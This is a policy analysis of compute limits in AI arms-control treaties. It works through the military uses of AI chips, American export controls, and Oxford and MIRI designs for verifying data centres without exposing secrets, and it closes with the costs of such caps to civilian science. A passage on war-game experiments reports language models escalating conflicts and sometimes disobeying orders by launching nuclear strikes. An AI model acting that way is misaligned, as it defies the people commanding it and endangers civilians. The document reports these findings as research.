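| Simulating weapons | None | Could rule out the largest machines | Misses machines without AI chips |

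### Training frontier models

A training cap would affect armed forces because they rely on many of the same models as everyone else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. If a treaty stopped those companies from training larger models, armed forces would also lose their source of better ones. MIRI's draft would apply the same cap to defence ministries that train their own models.

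An army could still adapt a model it already had. A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP needed for training at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text or images) that the model processes. To train a model of 100 billion parameters further on a billion tokens of military documents would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

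That is 6% of the amount at which MIRI's draft would require approval, and 16 H100s could do it in about 26 hours. Such training probably wouldn't make the model much more intelligent, but could teach it the names of weapons, the format of orders and the habits of a particular enemy.

### Running models in data centres: Maven

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that gathers intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Its largest public test has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the two countries strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

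Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general commercial model (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). In a federal lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, the American government said it had used another general commercial model, Grok from Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, 2026). Both companies also sell their models to the public, so a treaty that exempted civilian models would have exempted these two.

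Choosing targets probably takes little compute. Suppose a model of 100 billion parameters reads and writes a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for each target. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so 1,000 targets would need

1,000 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

About 23 H100s could do that in a day, even at a low utilisation of 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and hours of drone video would add much more work. But even a hundred times as much work would need only about 2,300 H100s, or 0.01% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A government under a national chip ceiling could easily reserve that many for its army and leave companies and universities with fewer chips instead.

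Planning and cyber operations could need far more compute if armies ran large numbers of AI agents around the clock. On the same assumptions, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses 10¹³ FLOP per second, so one H100 could run ten of them. A hundred thousand agents would need 10,000 H100s, and a million would need 100,000. A chip ceiling would matter here because the side with more chips could search for more weaknesses in the other's networks at once. A site limit would matter less, since the agents could run in many data centres.

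The Iran war also suggests that faster targeting doesn't translate directly into military success. The first day's 1,000 targets were more than double the daily average for the month. By July, according to a report that O'Connor cites, the American commander in the region had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and more chips wouldn't have solved that problem.

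On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

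If the press reports are right, limiting compute would have been an indirect way to prevent the strike. A smaller model working from the same outdated intelligence could have made the same mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

### Small models on drones and missiles

A drone that has to recognise a vehicle after losing its radio link needs a model small enough to run on board. Suppose the model has 100 million parameters and its developers train it on 10 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, that takes

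6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

or about four hours on a single H100 at 40% utilisation. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on a hundred times as much data, would need 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is still below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval, and a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish it in 11 days.

A lower cap wouldn't help much. To cover models this small, it would have to restrict training that a student could do on a rented chip, and inspectors would have to look for single chips.

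If a treaty counted drones' onboard processors as AI chips, and each had a tenth of an H100's speed, a swarm of more than 160 cooperating drones would count as a cluster above MIRI's 16-chip limit. Its owner would then have to keep it in a monitored facility. Drafters probably don't intend this, and an army would be unlikely to accept it. But exempting weapons would leave out one of the most direct military uses of AI.

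A training cap might still slow the improvement of these weapons indirectly. Developers can use large models to label training images, write flight software or produce practice scenarios, and better models would do these jobs better. But the models they already have can do all of them to some extent.

### Simulating weapons: El Capitan and Tuolumne

El Capitan, the California supercomputer from the first section, has a smaller companion called Tuolumne. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs both, lists 46,080 AMD MI300A chips in El Capitan, slightly more than the earlier estimate, and 4,608 in Tuolumne. Tuolumne has the same processors, network and file system as El Capitan, but exactly a tenth of the chips, memory and peak power.

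El Capitan does classified work, and Tuolumne is open to unclassified science. Digital Engineering's *AMD Powers Fast Supercomputer, El Capitan* lists climate modelling, drug discovery and earthquake modelling among Tuolumne's uses. But Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reports that El Capitan will also serve broader science. The uses of both machines include research on inertial confinement fusion, in which scientists crush a tiny capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. Digital Engineering names it as work for El Capitan, and Newswise's *LLNL Debuts Trio of Systems on New Top500 List* includes it in the open research planned for Tuolumne. This research is useful for developing a new source of energy and for maintaining hydrogen bombs.

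A training cap wouldn't apply to either machine's simulations, because they don't train a model, but a site limit might. By the laboratory's figure for 16-bit arithmetic, El Capitan has the capacity of about 18,000 H100s, and Tuolumne about 1,800. If the limits in *A Narrow Path* covered machines used for simulation, El Capitan would be illegal and Tuolumne would need a licence. But the government could divide El Capitan into two legal machines and wait longer for results. It could also move weapons work to Tuolumne, where a calculation that fits in its smaller memory would take about ten times as long. Tuolumne's peak power is 3.6 megawatts, so a secret copy would use less than the 10 megawatts that satellite searches have reliably detected.

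A national ceiling on AI chips has a larger gap, because a country can build a leading supercomputer without them. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine replaced El Capitan at the top of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, compared with El Capitan's 1.809 × 10¹⁸ (Kovac, 2026, *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*). LineShine has no GPUs and uses only central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every computer (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). TOP500 (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores in processors of 304 cores each, which makes 45,360 processors. El Capitan has almost the same number of chips, but an inspector counting AI chips would record none in LineShine.

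H100-equivalents are also a poor unit for this work. Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps, whereas AI developers can use much less precise ones. El Capitan's peak speed is about six times higher with 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. A treaty that counted 8-bit operations would do little to measure a country's ability to model a warhead.

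LineShine may do only civilian work, but a country that can build it can build a similar machine for weapons design. Weapons design also doesn't require the fastest machine. The United States designed its current warheads before it stopped nuclear testing in 1992, on computers far slower than one MI300A. A limit meant to restrict weapons simulation would have to cover nearly all large computers, including those used to forecast the weather.

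### Is compute a better guide to danger in military AI?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, propose limiting compute only for military AI. They accept that general limits are contentious because of their effects on innovation, privacy and the distribution of power. They hypothesize that compute is more closely correlated with specific risks in military systems than in AI generally. If so, a military limit could reduce danger without holding back other research.

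They call for studies of how compute affects the abilities behind autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. One study could put models of the same design, trained with 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, through the same war games and target-recognition tests. Researchers would plot the rate of dangerous behaviour against compute, then do the same for a civilian risk such as helping with fraud. The hypothesis would fail if the military results followed compute no more closely than the civilian ones.

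The study would have to measure power and error separately, because more compute might increase power while reducing error. A larger model could find more targets and also better distinguish a school from a barracks. The study would also have to vary the amount of human review. If one careful reviewer prevented more mistakes than a hundredfold change in compute, governments would do better to regulate review.

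Existing experiments offer little support for the hypothesis. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, played national leaders who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated conflicts, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, stronger reasoning didn't remove such behaviour, and models sometimes disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. Neither study tested the effect of compute, but they suggest that models of very different strength can be dangerous in command of an army.

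A limit on chips is most likely to limit military power in cyber operations and planning, where an army can use extra compute to run more AI agents. It is least likely to do so in drone warfare, because drones' models need very little compute.

A military limit also needs a definition of military compute. Fujimoto and Benz include any system that a country's armed forces develop, operate or use. By that definition, Claude became a military AI system when Maven ran it, and the limit would cover the commercial data centres involved. A narrower definition would let an army avoid the limit by renting models instead of building them. Under either definition, inspectors would have to find out what each computation is for, which they can't do through workload classification.

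### Why rules about AI weapons are hard to verify

Governments could regulate the weapons instead, for example by requiring a person to approve every strike. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, concluded that countries today have a very limited ability to verify each other's compliance with rules on AI weapons, and that this ability would still be limited after five years of work.

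Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. But a drone that needs permission to fire and one that doesn't may differ only in a line of software, which emits nothing an inspector could measure. The drone's owner could also change that line after the inspectors left.

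The closest precedent may be the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. They think military AI will probably be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

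A rule requiring human approval of targets might not achieve its purpose even if everyone obeyed it, because officers could approve targets they had barely examined. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in Maven's case, but Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. A better rule might require a minimum review time or a record of who checked what, but another country would struggle to confirm either during a war.

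Unverified rules may still be useful. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their military AI without agreeing to any limits. They also suggest that each country might want its enemy's weapons to stay under human control, because a fully autonomous arsenal could be more dangerous than a hostile general. Such a shared interest gives both sides some reason to keep a promise neither can check.

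### American export controls as a trial

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a real trial of a chip limit, but unlike a treaty, they lack China's consent and don't restrict the American armed forces.

The US export controls of 2022 had an explicit military purpose. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, stated that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare. It also named the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau therefore had at least three of the four military uses in mind. It gave surveillance of Chinese citizens as a further reason for the controls.

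American officials had first tried to restrict particular users. In 2015 they blacklisted four organisations involved with Chinese supercomputers that they believed served nuclear weapons work. They added five more in 2019 and seven in 2021, citing military ties. But the bureau said that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian and military industries to share technology, made it harder to tell which goods were for forbidden uses. The 2022 rule therefore required a licence to send the most advanced chips to anyone in China, including civilian users such as hospitals, and officials would normally refuse one.

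In January 2026 the bureau partly returned to judging individual users. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Exporters must certify that the sale doesn't break the rules on military users, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory tests the performance of a sample from each shipment, but officials depend heavily on the paperwork to find out what happens to the chips in China.

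The same rule sets something close to a national ceiling. Shipments of a given chip, such as the H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. A treaty could use a similar ratio, but it would have to count every type of chip, including China's own.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could avoid the restrictions on shipments by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

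The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. At about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, an H100 scores 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a century to reach 10²⁷. It also has more than 30 times the computing power of the 23 H100s in the targeting example. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing frontier training than to stopping anyone from using a finished model.

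Data centres that share their workload count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule simply by dividing a customer's chips among several sites. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now generally need a licence too.

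Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered. A Chinese video game studio and a Chinese drone maker would face the same threshold, although the law firm Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and viewers. The firm describes the wider aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes.

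### What the controls have changed

The controls have probably reduced the amount of AI compute in China. Epoch AI estimates that China has added far less compute than the United States since 2022. The size of the reduction is uncertain because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Smuggling and Huawei's production have made up part of any shortfall.

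Some evidence suggests that chip shortages slow Chinese AI companies. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely. The forecast comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. If it proves right, the People's Liberation Army would also wait longer for better Chinese models.

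Limits on chips may not prevent military simulation, however. The 2022 rule targeted Chinese supercomputers, partly because of their use in nuclear weapons design. Work on LineShine's hardware started in 2023, and three years later it was the fastest machine in the public ranking. The controls may have delayed it or raised its cost, but they didn't keep China from building it.

The effect on China's armed forces is much harder to judge, since armies don't publish how much compute they need or what they have given up for lack of it. Based on the arithmetic, the effect seems small except on frontier training and running very large numbers of agents. Chinese companies own about 1.12 million H100-equivalents, nearly 500 times the 2,300 in the more demanding version of the targeting example. In a war, the Chinese government could take chips from civilian users first.

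## Could military data centres be checked without exposing secrets?

Inspectors could in principle check what a military data centre computes without seeing its data, but nobody has built a system that does this, and armed forces might refuse to let one in even if it existed. A report from Oxford and a working draft from MIRI both set out designs that rely mainly on existing technology. The Oxford report estimates that a robust system would take one to three years of intense effort.

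### Why inspections can make a country less safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that governments often refuse inspections because inspectors who search a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, they argue, because a government could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

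In their model, a deal has to meet two conditions. The inspecting side must see enough to make cheating unprofitable, and it must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and use its new advantage. For a deal monitored only by spies and satellites, and ignoring the discount on future gains, the condition on cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and S is the largest reward the other side can offer for keeping the deal. G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the chance that cheating is discovered multiplied by the reward the cheater would lose.

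Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 50 and k is 1, so the right side equals 4. If τ is 0.2, the reward must be at least 14. If better intelligence raises τ to 0.8, a reward of 5 is enough. Inspections also raise τ, but they may shift the military balance. If no level of access satisfies both conditions, the two sides can't make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements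 covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

Besides secrecy, unwillingness to make a deal is an obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which is about nuclear weapons, argues that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are seriously open to a deal.

A military data centre's secrets include its location, which tells an enemy where to strike, its models, which could be stolen and copied, and the questions officers ask those models, which could reveal their plans. Location is the hardest to protect at large sites, because satellites can already find most data centres above about 10 megawatts. Inspectors would give away little by visiting a site that the other side's intelligence agencies already know about. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the same point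 about any secret that spies have already uncovered.

### What an exemption would allow

The simplest way to protect military secrets is to exempt military sites from inspection. Harack and colleagues imagine a country where inspectors can check 80% of the computing hardware perfectly and the other 20% not at all. They say that whether this is acceptable depends on the agreement's political purpose. It also depends on the cap, as the table shows for a country with 10 million H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation.

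| Exempt chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300, enough for the more demanding targeting example in the previous section | 13 days | 34 years |
| 100,000, or 1% of the stock | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 2 million, or 20% of the stock | 21 minutes | Two weeks |

A small exemption would do little harm under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but would be enough to break MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. Someone would also have to make sure the exemption stayed small. If inspectors couldn't count the chips at military sites, a government could claim that the army had any missing chips, or move a company's forbidden training run to an exempt base.

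Without an exemption, an army would have to show its rivals where its computers are and possibly what they do. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms.

Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise for countries that worry mainly about each other's development of new models. Armed forces could run finished models at secret sites but train new ones only at large, known sites. A country that left the agreement would put its training sites at risk of attack, but its armed forces would keep at least some of the computers they needed to fight. The other side would have less reason to strike first, but it would still need evidence that nobody was training models at the secret sites.

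### One warhead or three

Inspectors can reduce the conflict by measuring only what they need to know, as they did under the 1987 missile treaty. The banned SS-20 had three warheads, and the permitted, longer-range SS-25 had one. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The two sides agreed to check using the neutron detector mentioned in the previous section, which measures neutrons, particles that a warhead's nuclear material gives off.

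The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at two Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections the team measured only the outside of each canister, while the escorts watched and recorded the same data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened at the end.

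If every warhead gave off about the same number of neutrons, an SS-20's reading would have been about three times as high as an SS-25's, so even a margin of 50% would have been enough to tell them apart. The Americans could use the test to learn how many warheads were inside without seeing the missile's design. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the test was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

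The inspected country also needs to know that the detector doesn't measure anything else. Under the later START treaty, the inspecting side had to provide one of nearly every item in its detector sets for the other side to buy or examine, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. Sandia Lab News reports that both START and New START inspectors used equipment that Sandia had originally designed for the missile treaty.

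An AI chip has no such fixed signature, because it can switch from a permitted program to a forbidden one in seconds. A treaty may also depend on details visible only in the code and data, such as which model the chips are training. Both the Oxford and the MIRI designs therefore replace the neutron detector with a computer that reads the secret data and reports only whether the work obeyed the rules.

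### A neutral data centre

The Oxford design depends on cryptographic commitments. The usual kind is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can realistically reconstruct the file from its hash. A country can therefore hand over a hash today and prove later that it hasn't altered the file.

The check would proceed in four steps:

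1. Both sides inspect the military data centre's equipment and install cameras and other sensors that reveal tampering without showing what the chips compute.
2. While the chips work, the inspected equipment hashes the code and data and sends the hashes to the other side. Either Confidential Computing, the chip security feature described earlier, or special network hardware could do this.
3. The owner sends encrypted copies of the original files to a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, which both sides guard and monitor. The inspecting side sends its tests there.
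4. Computers in the neutral centre confirm that the files match the hashes, run the tests, report the result and erase the data.

If the rule were a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspecting side would learn that a training run had stayed below it, but would not see the model or its training data. It would have to trust that the inspected equipment had hashed everything and that nobody had tampered with the neutral centre. Either side might reserve the right to destroy the centre's memory if someone attacked it.

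The owner, in turn, would worry that even a one-word test result could give away a secret. For example, a dishonest test could report "pass" only if the files mentioned a particular air base. Both sides could read the test code beforehand, but the inspecting side would want to hide some of the questions so that the owner couldn't prepare a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest using further programs to check the hidden parts, and say this needs more research.

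If the automatic tests gave an unclear result, a human assessor could examine the files inside the centre and send out only a yes or no. Unlike a computer, the assessor would remember the files afterwards, so the report considers banning assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. The most extreme version would have them live in isolation, which the report calls unworkable in most cases.

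Parts of this system exist. Nvidia's H100 chip has a security feature called Confidential Computing, but Nvidia didn't design it to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Hashing and network equipment are mature technologies, but engineers still have to combine them into something that both sides trust. Nobody has built the neutral centre, and no publicly known solution to its security problems is robust enough. The method also can't by itself check models that use the internet or other outside tools while they work, as many military AI agents probably would.

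### Sealed containers for armed forces

The neutral centre protects an army's data but not the location of its computers. To hide the location too, Harack and colleagues propose putting AI chips in an ordinary shipping container. Engineers from both sides would inspect the chips at a joint facility, fit sensors and seal the container. The army could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that the seal was intact and the chips were being used within the rules. This evidence would travel through the army's own network, which would disguise where it came from. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back for inspection.

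The inspecting side would know what was in the container and whether its work was allowed, but not where the container was. It would have to trust that the army couldn't open the container or copy its secret keys without setting off an alarm. Several independent sensors and keys would make undetected tampering harder, because the army would have to defeat all of them at once.

The army, by contrast, would worry that an enemy could locate its containers by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small artificial earthquake and checking when each container's sensors recorded it. A few such events from different places would be enough to calculate a container's position. Shielding, less sensitive sensors and deliberately imprecise timing would help, though none is perfect.

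Repairs would also be awkward, since every broken chip would mean a trip to the joint facility or working without it. But this may not happen often. At the Illinois supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a container with 100 chips would lose about one every two years. Other parts would fail too, but an army could pack a few spares. The report calls the idea highly speculative and cites no working prototype.

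### MIRI's low-trust design

Military officials may not want to send their files to another country, even in encrypted form. Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that keeps all confidential data on site. Engineers would add the system to existing data centres, and neither country would have to trust a chip made by the other.

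The system has two parts. The first is a set of network taps on the links that carry requests and answers into and out of groups of AI chips. The taps hash all the traffic without interpreting it and send only the hashes to the inspecting side. The owner keeps the original traffic or a way to reproduce it.

The second part is a small, isolated group of computers inside the same data centre, possibly just three racks. One computer belongs to the owner, one to the inspecting side and one to a third party. The inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and looks for forbidden uses. If all three find nothing wrong, the inspecting side might receive only the list of hashes it picked. If their results differ, nothing is released and an investigation starts.

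Simple optical parts stop the computers from sending anything else. A splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together, gives both sides a copy of every outgoing message. The owner's equipment then receives the message and resends it with different timing, which removes anything hidden in the light signal or its delays. A second splitter lets the inspecting side confirm that the owner forwarded the message unchanged. Both countries can examine these parts under a microscope, which they can't usefully do with an advanced chip.

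Each side has to trust its own computer, these optical parts, and the guards and cameras that prevent tampering. Cankaya avoids shared chips because of past experience in nuclear arms control. Researchers in that field have built devices that analyse a warhead's radiation and report only a yes or no, but after three decades they still haven't produced a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very simple chip.

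Random checks would make repeated cheating risky. 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 0.1% of the work, according to the sampling formula in the section on counting chips. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work is the output of about 100 chips, which would need 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Monthly checks over that period would almost certainly detect the violation, provided that the work left traces in the recorded traffic.

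That condition is a weakness for a treaty that limits training. The taps record requests and answers, but not the traffic on the fast links between chips, which are harder to tap. To monitor training, engineers would have to cover those links too or put the whole training cluster inside one monitored boundary. The draft suggests sampling the fast links at random, but engineers are still testing whether this is practical.

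The system can also leak small amounts of information, because a computer rigged to report false disagreements could send the inspecting side one bit with each. Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults and warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The design doesn't hide the site's location either, so it is better suited to a large military data centre already visible to satellites than to a secret one.

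Many of the system's parts are on sale or exist as prototypes. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 commercial devices to tap and record its network in Frankfurt. Cankaya has repeated a small language model's calculations bit for bit, which removes one source of false disagreements. But nobody has assembled the full system or let a hostile team try to break it.

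A zero-knowledge proof might replace the three computers. It proves mathematically that a calculation followed the rules and reveals nothing else about it, so the inspecting side's equipment would never handle the army's data. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. By the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the same chip would take about half a second to do the processing itself. Proving every calculation is therefore impractical, but proving a random sample may be feasible. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none revealed a violation, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of requests broke the rules.

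### When the sensors leak

Physical sensors don't read files, but they can still reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that measuring one chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from the model it is running, even with Confidential Computing switched on. They judge that combined readings from many chips don't pose the same danger, although these still show roughly how much computation took place.

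The detectors described in the section on recognising training differ in how much they could expose. Even at its reduced rate, the probe on an H200's power cable took about 39,000 readings a second, far more than the 1,000 that can expose data. The proposed meter for a whole site needs only two readings a second and measures all the chips' power use together, so an army would have much less reason to object to it. If inspectors needed the faster probe, its readings could go to the neutral centre or to MIRI's isolated computers, which would release only the verdict.

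### Why civilian sites would come first

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres checkable in about a year. A more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work.

These estimates look optimistic for military sites. According to the same report, no civilian AI data centre today is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a leading cyber power, and fixing this will take years. Cankaya gives goals rather than a forecast: installation within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

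Harack and colleagues think early versions could work for civilian AI, where a leak would usually cost a company money rather than expose a country to attack. Companies also have less need to hide where their data centres are. At these sites, engineers could measure how often the equipment fails or raises false alarms before asking a military to accept it. Civilian sites also hold most of the chips that train frontier models.

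Military sites would in effect be exempt until the checks reached them. The two sides could limit the risk by agreeing on a maximum number of military chips and letting inspectors count them without examining what they were used for. Armed forces could also make later inspections easier by keeping AI chips away from weapons and other secret equipment, as the Oxford report recommends. El Capitan would be one of the hardest machines to open to foreign inspectors because it is in a nuclear weapons laboratory.

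## What would a limit cost civilian science?

Inspectors would probably reach civilian data centres before military ones, so a treaty would hinder scientists early. A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped three of the largest biology models yet built, while a cap of 10²⁵ would have stopped none of them. No training cap would apply to climate and molecular simulations, but MIRI's monitoring rule would cover nearly all the large machines that run them. The largest loss would probably come later, because some of the most striking scientific results of 2026 came from the general models that the treaties are meant to hold back.

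### Scientific models against the caps

Most AI models built for a single science are small. One version of ESM2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences, took about 10²¹ FLOP to train. An older protein model, ProtBERT, took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to *ProtModernBERT* (2026). GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

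The largest scientific models treat DNA or proteins as a kind of text. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned from 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb from the section on military power, six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took

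6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's compute at about twice that of ESM3, a protein model, and 150 times that of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This fits the figure of "over" 10²⁴ FLOP in Biohub's *ESM3* and implies about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP for AlphaFold. Basecamp Research says EDEN, its 2026 model for designing gene therapies and antibiotics, took 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,008 Nvidia chips. The company compares EDEN's scale to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 took at least five times as much compute.

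| Model | Field | Training FLOP | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 (150 million parameters) | Proteins | About 10²¹ | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10²¹ | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| GraphCast | Weather | About 8 × 10²¹ | Just under | Under | Under | Under |
| AlphaFold | Protein shapes | About 1.4 × 10²² | Over | Under | Under | Under |
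| ESM3 | Proteins | Over 10²⁴ | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| EDEN | DNA | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Over | Over | Under | Under |

Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train the last three again without an exemption, and a new AlphaFold would need approval. Miotti's treaty would go further by banning possession and use, so laboratories would have to delete their copies of Evo 2. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would not require a licence for any of the seven models.

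### Would smaller models do?

A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would be a minor nuisance if a model half the size of EDEN worked nearly as well, which seems likely for some tasks. Evo 2 also comes in a version with 7 billion parameters, which would have stayed below 4 × 10²³ FLOP even if it had trained on all 9 trillion letters. The large version completed unfinished genes more accurately. But in a test of which single-letter mutations in protein-coding DNA cause disease, the large version ranked fourth and the small one fifth, behind three models that were more specialised. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a review, likewise concludes that large general-purpose models usually do worse in biology than smaller ones built for the field.

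EDEN's results are the best evidence for large models. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) gave the model 30 letters of DNA from a chosen place in the human genome and had it design enzymes that insert a large piece of DNA there. The enzymes worked in 63% of cases, and half of those tested in human cells were active. The same model designed small antibacterial proteins, 97% of which were active. These results show that a model of this size is useful, but not that it needed to be this large. With half the compute, EDEN would have been just under the ban.

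Scientists also build on general models, where a low cap would affect much smaller projects. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of 15 open models, most small enough to run on one chip. All 15 took more than 10²² FLOP to train, so MIRI's draft would have required approval for 13 of them and banned the other two.

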